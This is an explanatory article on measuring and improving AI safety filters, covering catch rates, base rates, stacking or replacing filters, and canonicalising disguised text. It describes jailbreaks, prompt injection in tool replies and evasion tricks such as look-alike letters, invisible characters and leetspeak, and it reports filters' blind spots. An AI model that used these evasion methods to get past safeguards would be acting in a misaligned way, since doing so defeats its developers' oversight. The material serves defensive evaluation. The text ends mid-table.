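# Extending an AI Safety Filter and Showing That It Has Improved

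## Safety filters and how their errors are counted

A safety filter is a classifier or a set of rules that screens an AI model's inputs, outputs, or both, and flags or blocks whatever breaks the developer's policy. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run filters alongside the model, largely to keep people from getting help with weapons, cyberattacks and similar harms. Research papers also call these filters guardrails, guard models or safety classifiers.

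Filters have to deal with two main kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model give an answer that its developer has tried to block, through training or a filter. A prompt injection is an instruction that someone puts in a prompt, or in an email, web page or other material the model reads, to divert the model from the task its user or developer gave it.

Developers also train models themselves to decline harmful requests. That training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, whereas a filter is a separate component that a developer can add, adjust or remove without retraining the model. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released a single model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block work in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant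 safeguards lifted. A developer can also change what a filter blocks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, that model's cyber safeguards match Fable 5's except that they let users search source code for vulnerabilities, which helps defenders, while still blocking the same search in compiled programs, where attackers have more use for it.

An attacker must therefore defeat two layers. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, counts a jailbreak as successful only if the filter lets the exchange through and the model produces harmful content.

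### What filters read

A filter in front of the model reads only the prompt. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an open-weight filter of this kind, which anyone may download. Blocking a prompt before it reaches the model saves the computation needed to generate an answer, but the prompt alone does not show how the model will respond. A filter behind the model reads only the response, and it can miss a harmful answer in coded language when the key to the code is in the prompt. An exchange classifier judges the response together with the prompt, so it has the information that each of the other two filters lacks.

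Anthropic has moved from filtering prompts and responses separately to filtering them together. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one classifier checks the prompt and another checks the response without access to the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer system starts with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of its text. If the probe scores an exchange as suspicious, a classifier that uses more compute reads both the request and the response. Anthropic (2026) reports that two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, have the same automated filters against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5.

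According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), gpt-oss-safeguard reads a written policy along with the content to classify, which can be a user's message, a model's response or a whole chat. Developers supply the policy with each request, so they can change what gets flagged by editing the policy, whereas a conventional classifier would need retraining. The following spring, OpenAI added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

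### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers give each input x a score s(x), higher for inputs that look more harmful, and the filter flags x if s(x) > t, where t is a threshold the developer picks. To set t, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, take a set of harmless prompts, decide what share α of them the filter may flag, and place t at the (1 − α) quantile of their scores. With 10,000 harmless prompts and α = 0.1%, ten of the prompts score above t.

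Developers can also set a filter's threshold from the scores that attacks receive. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies detectors that look for prompt injection in the record of an AI agent's tool calls. Its main threshold is the 20th percentile of the scores of attacks in the training data, so the detector flags 80% of those attacks. When a filter scores a response while the model is still writing it, one score above the threshold is enough to stop the response. The output classifier of Sharma and colleagues, for example, rescored the text at every token (a word or part of a word) and stopped the response at the first such score.

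A test set for counting a filter's errors contains A attacks and H harmless requests. The filter flags a of the attacks and h of the harmless requests.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Catch rate (true-positive rate) | a / A |
| False-positive rate | h / H |
| Refusal rate, the share of all traffic blocked | (a + h) / (A + H) |
| Precision, the share of flags that are right | a / (a + h) |
| Attack success rate, where w attacks achieve their aim despite the defences | w / A |

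(The refusal-rate formula assumes that every flag leads to a block.)

Each threshold produces one pair of catch rate and false-positive rate, the filter's operating point. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises all thresholds at once. It is the probability that a randomly drawn attack scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless request, with ties counting half:

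AUROC = P(s(attack) > s(harmless)) + ½ · P(s(attack) = s(harmless))

AUROC is 0.5 for a filter that ranks at random and 1 for one that ranks perfectly. An attack family is a group of attacks that share one method. Because AUROC does not depend on the threshold, it can stay high even when a filter misses most of an attack family at the strict threshold in use.

The refusal rate and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse in published figures. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system refused 0.05% of queries in production traffic, which is a refusal rate. Anthropic's summary of the same work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, gives the figure as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false-positive rate. The confusion matters little in ordinary traffic, because nearly all of it is harmless and the refusal rate is therefore a rough upper bound on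 the false-positive rate. On a test set that is half attacks, the refusal rate is almost no guide to the false-positive rate.

Attack success rate also needs care because it measures the model and its filter together. In the automated tests of Sharma and colleagues, the model without classifiers refused 14% of jailbreak attempts and the guarded system refused over 95%, so the difference shows what the classifiers added. But the attack success rate can also fall without a filter. On a prompt-injection benchmark that Anthropic ran without its extra protections, the chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts was 83.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% for Claude Haiku 5.5. A developer who launched a new filter with the new model could easily credit the filter with the model's improvement. Wang and colleagues avoid this by also reporting the share of attacks that the filter alone lets through,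 which is one minus the catch rate.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 90 of those, a catch rate of 90%. The chance that a given flag is right depends mostly on how many of the other 999,900 exchanges the filter also flags.

| False-positive rate | Flags on harmful exchanges | Flags on harmless exchanges | Refusal rate | Precision |
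|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 1.01% | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 0.06% | 15% |

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds strict, and yet it leaves more than a hundred wrong flags for every right one. The general formula, which Abbasi and colleagues use for their detectors, takes the base rate π (the share of exchanges that are harmful), the catch rate c and the false-positive rate f:

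precision = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

When π is tiny, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. If the filter in the second row caught all 100 harmful exchanges, its precision would rise to only 17%. Halving its false-positive rate instead would raise precision to 26%.

At a given base rate, the share of flags that are right depends on the ratio c/f. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, calculates that this ratio must be 99 for half of all flags to be right at a base rate of 1%. By the same formula, it must be 9,999 in the example above, where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful. Even a filter that caught every harmful exchange would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01%.

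Test sets tend to make this problem hard to see because they contain far more attacks than real traffic does. In the eleven evaluations of agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors catches 77.1% of attacks and flags 19.2% of the harmless sessions in their test pool. If half the sessions in a test set were attacks, about 80% of its flags would be right. At an attack rate of 2%, which is still high compared with the example above, 7.6% would be right.

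Developers rarely know the true base rate, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. In its example, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.6% when one interaction in a hundred is an attack, but only 8.3% when one in a thousand is.

A filter with low precision can still be usable if a flag only sends the exchange to a second check, which takes some computation and perhaps adds a short delay. If every flag ended the conversation instead, about 10,000 people a day would lose a legitimate answer in the case shown in the first row of the table. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second check, roughly a hundred times the share that the whole system refused.

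### What counts as an improvement

The quickest way to raise a filter's catch rate is to lower its threshold. The inputs' scores don't change, so the filter is no better at distinguishing attacks from harmless requests, and it flags more of both. A threshold below the lowest score makes the catch rate and the false-positive rate both 100%. Even a filter that flagged 30% of its inputs at random would catch about 30% of attacks.

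For example, one detector from Tehabsim and colleagues, which reads the internal signals of Meta's Llama 2 model, caught 11.4% of one attack family at a false-positive rate of 5.4%. At a slightly lower threshold, it caught the whole family, but its false-positive rate rose to 7.6%. Someone who reported only the catch rates could present this as a nearly ninefold gain. With the traffic in the example above, the increase of 2.2 percentage points would mean about 22,000 more harmless exchanges flagged every day.

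Lowering the threshold is sometimes the right decision, for instance when the harm has become more likely or more serious. Developers choose different balances between the two kinds of error for different purposes. Sharma and colleagues built their first prototype primarily for robustness, and it refused substantially more than the versions they later designed for deployment. But moving a threshold reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, so a claim that the filter itself has improved needs different evidence.

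A new version is an improvement if it catches more attacks at the same false-positive rate, or flags fewer harmless requests at the same catch rate, on inputs that were not used to build it.

Under the first part of this definition, the developer must fix one rate before comparing the other. If the old version catches 90% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.05% and the new one catches 94% at 0.2%, these figures do not show which is better. The developer has to raise the new version's threshold until it also flags 0.05% of harmless requests, then measure again how many attacks it catches. If it now catches 88%, it is worse at that false-positive rate, though it may still be better at a higher one. When Cunningham and colleagues compare probes with other classifiers, they first set each classifier's threshold so that it refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations,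 and then measure attack success. The 0.1% is strictly a refusal rate, but it is close to the false-positive rate as long as few of those conversations are attacks.

The second part is harder to satisfy because "building" includes setting the threshold and choosing among candidate versions, as well as training. A threshold chosen to flag 0.1% of a set of harmless prompts will always flag 0.1% of that set, so the harmless test prompts have to be new, as well as the attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on one set of prompts and measure false positives on another.

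Cunningham and colleagues come close to meeting this condition for attacks. They tested their probes on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers (people who try to defeat a defence in order to measure it) whose exchanges were all kept out of the training data. But when they combined pairs of classifiers, they chose each classifier's weight to minimise attack success on that same test set. This probably had little effect on the score of their best combination, a probe with a small external classifier, since equal weights did almost as well. Under a strict reading of the definition, though, those attacks helped to build the combined filter, so its score on them is somewhat inflated.

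## Reasons to extend an existing filter and reasons to replace it

When attacks get past a filter, its developer can add a second component beside it or replace it with a new filter. Retraining the old filter on the new attacks counts as replacement, because it changes the filter's weights and so could change its output for any input.

### The case for extending

By the time a filter has been in service for a year, its developer has usually added training examples after incidents, written rules against particular abuses and adjusted thresholds when users complained about blocked requests. Some of these fixes may exist only in the filter, for example if an engineer wrote a rule after an incident and nobody saved the prompts. A new filter could then let through attacks that the developer had already dealt with, and no test set would contain them.

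Adding a component avoids that loss. If the old filter keeps its threshold and the system blocks whatever either filter flags, every attack that the old filter caught stays blocked, even if the new filter is bad. The new filter can still flag legitimate requests, so the developer has to check for that. A developer who retrains the old filter also has to check for attacks that it no longer catches. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer instead averages the two filters' scores, because a low score from the new filter can bring an attack's average below the threshold.

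An addition's effect is also easy to measure, because the developer can run the same test with the new component on and off and compare the results. If the component blocks too many harmless requests after deployment, the developer can remove it and return to the previous system.

Another reason not to keep retraining one shared model is that training it only on examples of a new threat can make it worse at detecting the threats it learned earlier. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Training from scratch on old and new examples together avoids it, but costs more and means checking every category again.

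Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, built a filter called RouteGuard around this argument. It has five small classifiers, called experts, which cover AI agents' actions, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct, and social risks such as hate speech. A router first reads each conversation and chooses which experts should examine it, or none if it looks safe. RouteGuard then reports every violation that any chosen expert finds. To cover a new threat, the developers train another expert, leave the existing ones unchanged, and update the router to send relevant conversations to the new expert.

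To test this, Mo and colleagues introduced the five domains one after another. They added an expert to RouteGuard each time, and fine-tuned single classifiers of three sizes on the same sequence. The single classifiers became worse at naming the category of a violation, while RouteGuard kept its performance better. However, the comparison favours RouteGuard. Its router was trained on a 20% sample from all the domains, including the old ones, while the single classifiers were apparently trained on only the newest domain at each step. Mixing old examples into new training is a common remedy for forgetting, so a fairer test would have trained the single classifiers on the same sample too. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from freezing the experts.

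A developer who still has the old data can also retrain a single model on all the data, and Mo and colleagues tested this too. They relabelled 32,460 conversations from nine public datasets using one list of 15 categories, held out two of the datasets, and trained both kinds of filter on the other seven. The table gives each kind's best F1 score, which combines precision P and catch rate c as 2Pc/(P + c), scaled here from 0 to 100. The category scores are averages over the 15 categories.

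| Test conversations | Task | RouteGuard | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training sources | Safe or unsafe | 91.5 | 91.4 |
| From the training sources | Naming the category | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| From the two sources kept out | Safe or unsafe | 66.3 | 66.1 |
| From the two sources kept out | Naming the category | 31.0 | 28.9 |

RouteGuard's advantage is mostly in naming the type of violation, and even there it is small. The F1 scores for the decision to block or allow are practically equal, although RouteGuard's overall accuracy on the unfamiliar sources is somewhat better, at 87.1% against 84.8%. A developer who can retrain on all the data therefore loses little by doing so. The case for frozen experts is strongest when full retraining is too slow or too expensive, or when the old data are gone.

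In its own domain, the smallest agent-safety expert scored 94.4, while a single model of the same size scored 80.6. On non-violent misconduct the single model was slightly ahead, 82.6 to 81.5, and the larger single models also beat the larger experts on social risks. A separate classifier probably helps more with agent safety than with domains that overlap, because an agent that deletes emails without permission breaks a rule quite unlike those on hate speech or weapons.

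RouteGuard also lacks the guarantee that a plain addition gives. If the router classifies a conversation as safe, no expert checks it. The developers update the router with every new expert, so an update can make the system miss an attack that an old expert would still have detected.

### What a second filter adds

Suppose the old filter misses 20% of attacks and the new one, tested alone, misses 40%. The system blocks whatever either filter flags, so an attack gets through only if both miss it. How often that happens depends on how their errors overlap. Out of 1,000 attacks, the old filter misses 200:

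| Overlap of errors | Share of those 200 that the new filter catches | Attacks both miss |
|---|---|---|
| The new filter catches everything the old one misses | 100% | 0 (0%) |
| The errors are independent | 60% | 80 (8%) |
| The new filter catches only what the old one already caught | 0% | 200 (20%) |

The new filter catches 60% of all attacks in every row, so its overall catch rate does not show whether it is worth adding. The useful figure is its catch rate on the attacks that the old filter misses:

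combined miss rate = old filter's miss rate × (1 − new filter's catch rate on those misses)

Developers should be wary of the 8%, because some attacks are harder than others for almost any filter. Suppose half the attacks are easy, and the old filter misses none of these while the new one misses 10%. On the hard half, the old filter misses 40% and the new one 70%. The averages are still 20% and 40%. Even if the errors are independent within each half, 28% of the hard attacks and none of the easy ones get past both filters, which makes 14% overall. An attacker who notices which attacks work will use the hard kind, and will then succeed 28% of the time.

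False positives can add up in all three rows of the table, because the filters' overlap on attacks doesn't determine their overlap on harmless requests. If each filter flags 0.05% of harmless requests, the two together flag between 0.05% (when they flag the same ones) and 0.10% (when they never do). If their errors are independent, the combined rate is f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂, which is almost exactly the sum at such low rates. In the worst case, the developer doubles the number of wrongly blocked requests without catching any more attacks.

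The pair therefore has to catch more attacks than the old filter would catch alone with its threshold lowered until it also flags 0.10% of harmless requests. Otherwise, the second filter adds expense without improving detection.

The choice of a second filter therefore depends mainly on how different it is from the first. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that three classifiers gave to jailbreak attempts. Two were language models of different sizes that read the text, and the third was a probe. The two text classifiers ranked the attempts more alike than the probe and the larger text classifier did, even though all three had trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with the larger text classifier also lowered attack success more than combining the two text classifiers. (The study combined scores by weighted average, so the table above does not apply exactly.) A second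 detector that reads something different seems to help more than another of the same kind.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows in more detail how coverage differs. Fomin ran about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets through two public filters from Meta, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, and a probe on Llama 3.1 8B. He scored the probe on each dataset after training it on the others. The figures are catch rates, except in the last row.

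| Kind of input | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 69.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 71.2% |
| Injections hidden in emails, code or tables | 37.3% | 27.4% | 66.7% |
| Injections in the replies of an agent's tools | cannot process | cannot process | 99.2% |
| Attempts to extract a secret password | 100.0% | 15.2% | 79.2% |
| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 0.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% |

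The false-positive rates differ by a factor of 17, so the table does not show which filter is best. Fomin also set the probe's threshold to match each of the other filters' false-positive rates. At Llama Guard's rate of 3.0%, the probe still caught about twice as many jailbreaks (55.6%) and hidden injections (60.4%) as Llama Guard, but far fewer plain harmful requests (63.9%). Their difference in coverage is therefore not explained by their different false-positive rates. At Prompt Guard's rate of 0.4%, the probe caught only 20.4% of the jailbreaks, 20.5% of the hidden injections and 11.5% of the extraction attempts, and beat Prompt Guard only on plain harmful requests. The probe had appeared better than Prompt Guard on jailbreaks and hidden injections because it flagged far more harmless prompts.

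The table doesn't show how often two filters miss the same attack, but it does limit how much they could catch together. If a developer who runs Llama Guard adds Prompt Guard, the pair must catch at least as much of each category as the better of the two, and at most the sum. The pair would therefore catch between 48.5% and 77.4% of jailbreaks, and between 37.3% and 64.7% of hidden injections. On extraction attempts, the catch rate rises from 15.2% to 100%. The false-positive rate rises from 3.0% to at most 3.4%. This is about as good as the case for extending gets. The extraction result needs some caution, though, because nearly all those prompts share one system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and Prompt Guard may have been reacting to that single familiar text.

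### The case for replacing

A filter's input format can make it unsuitable for a new task. Prompt Guard and Llama Guard cannot accept descriptions of an AI agent's tools. Llama Guard also requires the user and the model to alternate strictly, which leaves no place for a message from a tool. Changing the threshold or adding training data does not fix these problems. A developer can rewrite the tool calls as ordinary text, as Fomin did to test Llama 3.1 8B as a judge of whether an input was safe. With a simple instruction, the model caught 21.5% of the attacks in tool replies.

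This argument applies only to input that the filter cannot represent. A company that adds an agent to its chatbot can keep Llama Guard on the chat and put a different filter on the tool calls. Fomin concludes that probes complement the older filters rather than replace them. The filter for tool calls will need its own testing. All of the tool-reply attacks came from one dataset, and while the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of that dataset at its default threshold, a probe on the smaller Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. Replacement makes more sense when most of the traffic has moved to the new format, because the old filter then has little left to check.

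A change of policy is a more general problem. Many filters, like gpt-oss-safeguard, receive the policy as part of their prompt, which should let a developer change it without retraining the filter. Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*. They compared how five such filters performed on familiar, general-purpose safety policies and on less familiar ones, including a set of rules for financial services that covers, for example, misconduct by financial firms and the disclosure of confidential information.

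They report that F1 fell by more than 24 points on unseen policies. On the basic decision between safe and unsafe, the published scores fell somewhat less between Aegis, a general-purpose test set, and the financial test set. Google's ShieldGemma 2B fell the most, by 19 points, while IBM's Granite Guardian fell by only 2. A fall between two test sets is also hard to interpret, because one set may be harder or contain a different share of violations.

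A comparison on the same test set avoids that problem. Developers make these filters by fine-tuning general language models, so Liu and colleagues also gave those models the financial policy and asked them to classify the same prompts. The table shows F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Filter and its general counterpart | Safe or unsafe: filter | Safe or unsafe: general model | Category: filter | Category: general model |
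|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B | 58 | 54 | 22 | 19 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 81 | 53 | 50 |
| ShieldGemma 2B, Gemma 2 2B | 65 | 81 | 44 | 19 |
| ShieldGemma 9B, Gemma 2 9B | 70 | 80 | 62 | 59 |
| Granite Guardian 8B, Granite 8B | 83 | 86 | 25 | 43 |

In four of the five pairs, the general model was better at telling violations from permitted requests, partly because it flagged more readily. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, caught 83% of violations, compared with Llama Guard's 55%, but also raised more false alarms. The larger Gemma pair is better evidence, because the general model caught 79% of violations and the filter 63%, with about the same number of false alarms, judging by their precision figures. This meets the definition of improvement given earlier. Specialised training seems to have somewhat reduced the filters' ability to apply an unfamiliar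 rule, though they were better at naming the category in four of the five pairs.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the filters learn to associate certain prompts with certain verdicts and make little use of the policy. Their remedy, Augmented Policy Training, changes the policy from one training example to the next so that the filter can't get the right answer from the prompt alone. One method deletes one to five categories at random and renumbers the rest, so the same prompt needs a different category label under a different policy. The other uses a language model to rewrite a guideline or add a category so that a previously permitted prompt becomes a violation.

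A version of Llama 3.2 1B trained on the changed examples together with the originals, about 48,000 in all, scored 83 on the financial policy, against 71 for the same model with ordinary fine-tuning. It also matched Granite Guardian 8B and beat the other larger filters, while its score on the familiar Aegis set stayed at 87. Repeating the original examples to reach the same amount of data gave only 67, so the gain did not come from more training. Each method was less effective alone. Deleting categories gave 77, and editing guidelines gave 67 because the resulting filter flagged every prompt.

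The remedy worked less well on Gemma 2 2B. It raised the score on the financial policy from 75 to 80, just below the general model's 81. It also lowered the catch rate from 64% to 57% on a separate set of harmful prompts from both familiar and unfamiliar categories. Liu and colleagues used 800 examples from the financial dataset to guide development, so the people choosing the final version already knew something about that policy. They did not study deliberate jailbreaks. Still, their results are a good reason to replace a filter that has memorised its training policy if that policy changes often.

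*The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a 2025 post from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, goes further and argues that developers should build filters from strong general models. Its benchmark, BELLS, contains 990 direct prompts, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions of them. The false-positive rate on direct harmless prompts counts for half of a system's score, and the catch rates on direct harmful prompts and on jailbreak versions of harmful prompts count for a quarter each. In tests run in January and February 2025, general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, simply asked to classify each prompt as harmful or benign, scored higher than a handful of specialised products.

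Some of the specialised filters recognised the form of a jailbreak but not its content. They flagged a harmless question inside a jailbreak template and let an obviously dangerous question through. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the direct requests in some of the most dangerous categories. The best specialised product, Nvidia's NeMo, was a general model with a long prompt.

These results count less against specialised filters than they seem to, because Prompt Guard and LLM Guard mainly look for attack techniques, and a developer might reasonably rely on the main model to refuse a direct request. CeSIA replies that a filter in real use faces every kind of threat, which is a fair point if it is the only filter, but much less so if it is one of several. Commenters on the post also objected that the harmless test prompts may have been too obviously harmless to reveal over-flagging,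 a known weakness of general models used as filters. They added that having a model check its own traffic roughly doubles the cost of running it. CeSIA's researchers suggested using a smaller model from the same family, at about 10% extra cost, but had not tested this.

Size could also explain some of the gap, since the general models were probably much larger than most of the filters. Another commenter reported that a separate study, STACK, found the same advantage with models of similar size and after adjusting for false positives. But Fomin's results show a clear exception on plain harmful requests. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of them and flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts, while Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of the same size, caught 85.8% and flagged 4.4%. The general model's results also depended heavily on how its instructions were worded. Across four wordings, it caught between 11% and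 93% of hidden injections, and with the wording that reached 93%, it flagged 18.9% of the harmless prompts.

General models therefore work better when a filter must cover many harms, some of them unforeseen, and the developer has enough computing power to run them. For a narrow and familiar kind of attack, a small specialised filter can perform better and use less computation. Developers can also combine the two by fine-tuning a general model as a filter on a wide range of generated examples. Anthropic does this, and *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* recommends it. CeSIA also tried a form of extension, a vote among three general models, which raised the best catch rate on 100 prompts from 90% to 94%, a difference of at most four prompts.

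### Cost, delay and accumulated false positives

Each filter that reads all the traffic adds its full compute to the system's total. If the filters run one after another, their delays add up, and if they run in parallel, the user waits for the slowest. False positives also accumulate, so a developer can justify each addition individually and still end up with a system that blocks too many harmless requests. Ten additions that each flag 0.05% of harmless requests could together block up to 0.5%, which is more than the 0.38% refusal rate that, according to Cunningham and colleagues, limited the use of Anthropic's first system.

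Adding a layer can save money in a cascade, where only the exchanges that a cheap first filter flags go on to the expensive one. Anthropic's exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the earlier pair of classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues then cut the cost by a factor of 5.4 by putting a smaller classifier in front of it, rebuilding the main classifier on a newer model and making the software more efficient. The rebuilt main classifier alone accounted for a factor of three, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the smaller classifier and the more efficient software together.

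The saving brings a different risk, because a cascade misses an attack if either stage misses it. If the two filters in the earlier example formed a cascade and their errors were independent, the system would catch 80% × 60% = 48% of attacks, compared with 92% under the either-filter rule. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

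### Choosing for each component

Most filter systems have several parts, and a developer can decide separately whether to extend or replace each one. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that got past Anthropic's original pair of classifiers, some of which worked because the response classifier was not given the request. More training on responses would not have supplied the request, so the response classifier was a good candidate for replacement.

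The prompt classifier, by contrast, also worked well when the researchers gave it the request and the response together, so they used it as the new exchange classifier without training it specially for that role. They could have kept the old response classifier as an extra layer, but chose the simpler design. In red-teaming, testers found serious weaknesses in the new system at less than half the previous rate, although that figure is based on only two such weaknesses.

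Later versions kept less of the old system. Anthropic fine-tuned a new exchange classifier from a newer model and began using a probe for the first stage of the cascade. A developer normally has to retrain a probe when the model it reads changes, but can keep using a classifier that reads text.

Anthropic did keep its method of producing training data through the early changes. The method starts from a written set of rules about what is harmful and what is not. This weakens the first argument for extending, that replacing an old filter loses the knowledge built into it. If a developer has saved past incidents as examples and written down the reasons for its rules, a replacement can learn from them. The argument still fully applies to a filter whose history nobody recorded. In that case, it is safer to leave the old filter running beside the new one until the developer has collected the attacks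 that only the old one catches.

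## General techniques and the experiments that isolate their effect

A change to a filter is most useful if it also works on attacks that nobody has collected yet. A general technique covers a whole class of inputs, whereas a blocklist of known test prompts catches only those prompts, even if it raises their catch rate to 100%.

Suppose a filter has a rule that flags the harmless word "banana". Someone who wants to evade it can replace any of the three a's with the Cyrillic letter а, which looks the same but is a different character to a computer. They can also put an invisible character in any of the five gaps between letters. That makes eight places with two options each, or 2⁸ = 256 spellings that all look like "banana" to a reader. If a tester reports one of them and the developer adds that exact string to a blocklist, the filter catches one more spelling. If the filter instead converts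 Cyrillic look-alikes to Latin letters and deletes invisible characters before it applies the rule, all 256 spellings become "banana". Rewriting text into one standard form like this is called canonicalisation.

To measure a technique's effect, a developer has to compare two versions of the system that differ only in that technique. Published experiments often also change something else, such as the size of a classifier or the amount of training data, so the technique can get credit for an effect it did not cause.

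### Canonicalisation, step by step

Two recent papers describe canonicalisation in detail. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it in a detector of AI-written text, which people try to evade with many of the same disguises. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) applies it in a safety filter for Polish. The table lists the usual steps, with an example of how each can damage legitimate text.

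| Step | What it does | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Replace look-alike letters | Turns Cyrillic and Greek letters into the Latin letters they resemble | The Russian word сор ("litter") becomes "cop" |
| Apply a Unicode normal form | Gives each character a single encoding | 2⁵ can become 25 |
| Remove accents | Turns é into e | The Polish word kąt ("angle") becomes kat ("executioner") |
| Delete invisible characters | Removes zero-width spaces and marks that set the direction of writing | Persian words lose a character that their standard spelling requires |
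| Repair spacing | Turns "b a n a n a" into "banana" and several spaces into one | Python code loses the indentation that determines its structure |
| Reverse digit substitutions | Turns "b4n4n4" into "banana" | "MP3" becomes "MPe" |
| Decode | Turns text in a standard encoding such as Base64 back into words | A random identifier becomes gibberish |

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, often allows more than one way to store the same text. For example, é can be one character or an e followed by a separate accent. The normal form NFC joins such pairs, and NFD splits them. NFKC and NFKD also replace variants such as superscripts and extra-wide letters with the ordinary character. None of the four turns a Cyrillic а into a Latin one, because Unicode treats them as different letters. A developer therefore needs a separate table of look-alikes. Mady and colleagues apply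 their table first, then replace curly quotes, dashes and fractions with plain equivalents. Next they split characters with NFKD, delete the accents and rejoin what is left with NFC. Finally they delete invisible characters and collapse repeated spaces.

The canonicaliser of Górski and colleagues handles look-alikes, spaced-out words, repeated letters and digit substitutions. It doesn't change web addresses, email addresses or numbers. It also doesn't try to restore Polish accents that an attacker has removed, because the original word is often impossible to recover and the classifier works fairly well without them.

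Neither pipeline decodes anything. A decoding step has to guess which strings are encoded, and it needs a limit on the number of rounds, because decoded text can contain more encoded text.

Developers can limit the damage by giving the rewritten text only to the filter and the original to the model. The Python code then reaches the model intact, and the lost indentation matters only if it changes the filter's decision. The filter can also score both versions and flag the input if either score is above the threshold. Like adding a second filter, this still catches everything that was caught before, but it uses more compute and may produce more false positives. A rewritten copy doesn't help a probe, however, because the probe reads the activations that the model produces from the original text.

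Another safeguard is to replace look-alike letters only in words that mix two alphabets. This leaves ordinary Russian unchanged, but it also misses any English word an attacker writes entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes.

### Testing canonicalisation on a Polish filter

Baszta is a small classifier, with 124 million parameters, for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. It was right only 41% of the time on hateful test messages with extra spaces inside the words. Górski and colleagues therefore added the canonicaliser and tested it on 520 harmful prompts under six disguises. They did not change the classifier's weights or thresholds, so the canonicaliser accounts for the whole difference between the scores with and without it.

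The table gives macro F1, the average F1 score across the five categories, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.496 on the undisguised prompts. The last two columns show how many of the classifier's verdicts (five per prompt) differ from its verdicts on the undisguised text.

| Disguise | Macro F1 without canonicaliser | Macro F1 with it | Changed verdicts without | Changed verdicts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
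| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0% |
| Digits for letters (leetspeak) | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing accents | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several combined | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |

The canonicaliser recovered about 70% of the macro F1 score lost to leetspeak. The exact F1 figures are somewhat unreliable because only four of the 520 prompts count as vulgar, but that category makes up a fifth of the score, so a different verdict on one or two prompts could move the total by several hundredths. The number of changed verdicts is better evidence. Leetspeak altered about 185 of 2,600 verdicts without the canonicaliser and about 62 with it.

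Górski and colleagues call the test "a partly closed loop". They generated the disguises themselves and wrote the canonicaliser to reverse them, and they had already trained the classifier on three of the six. The result shows that the canonicaliser works on disguises its developers thought of, but an attacker who knew about it would try something else.

The test also doesn't measure false positives, because none of the 520 prompts is harmless. Without the canonicaliser, the filter flags 5.5% of harmless Polish text at the same thresholds. A developer would have to repeat that measurement with the canonicaliser on, preferably using text with plenty of code, foreign names and product numbers.

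### Where to canonicalise

A developer who retrains a filter can canonicalise the training data, the text the finished filter reads, or both. Mady and colleagues tried every combination and tested the resulting detectors on 672,000 texts from RAID, a public benchmark for AI-text detection whose organisers keep the test labels secret. The table shows the share of AI-written texts each detector caught at a 1% false-positive rate on human writing.

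| Training data | Test text as received | Test text canonicalised |
|---|---|---|
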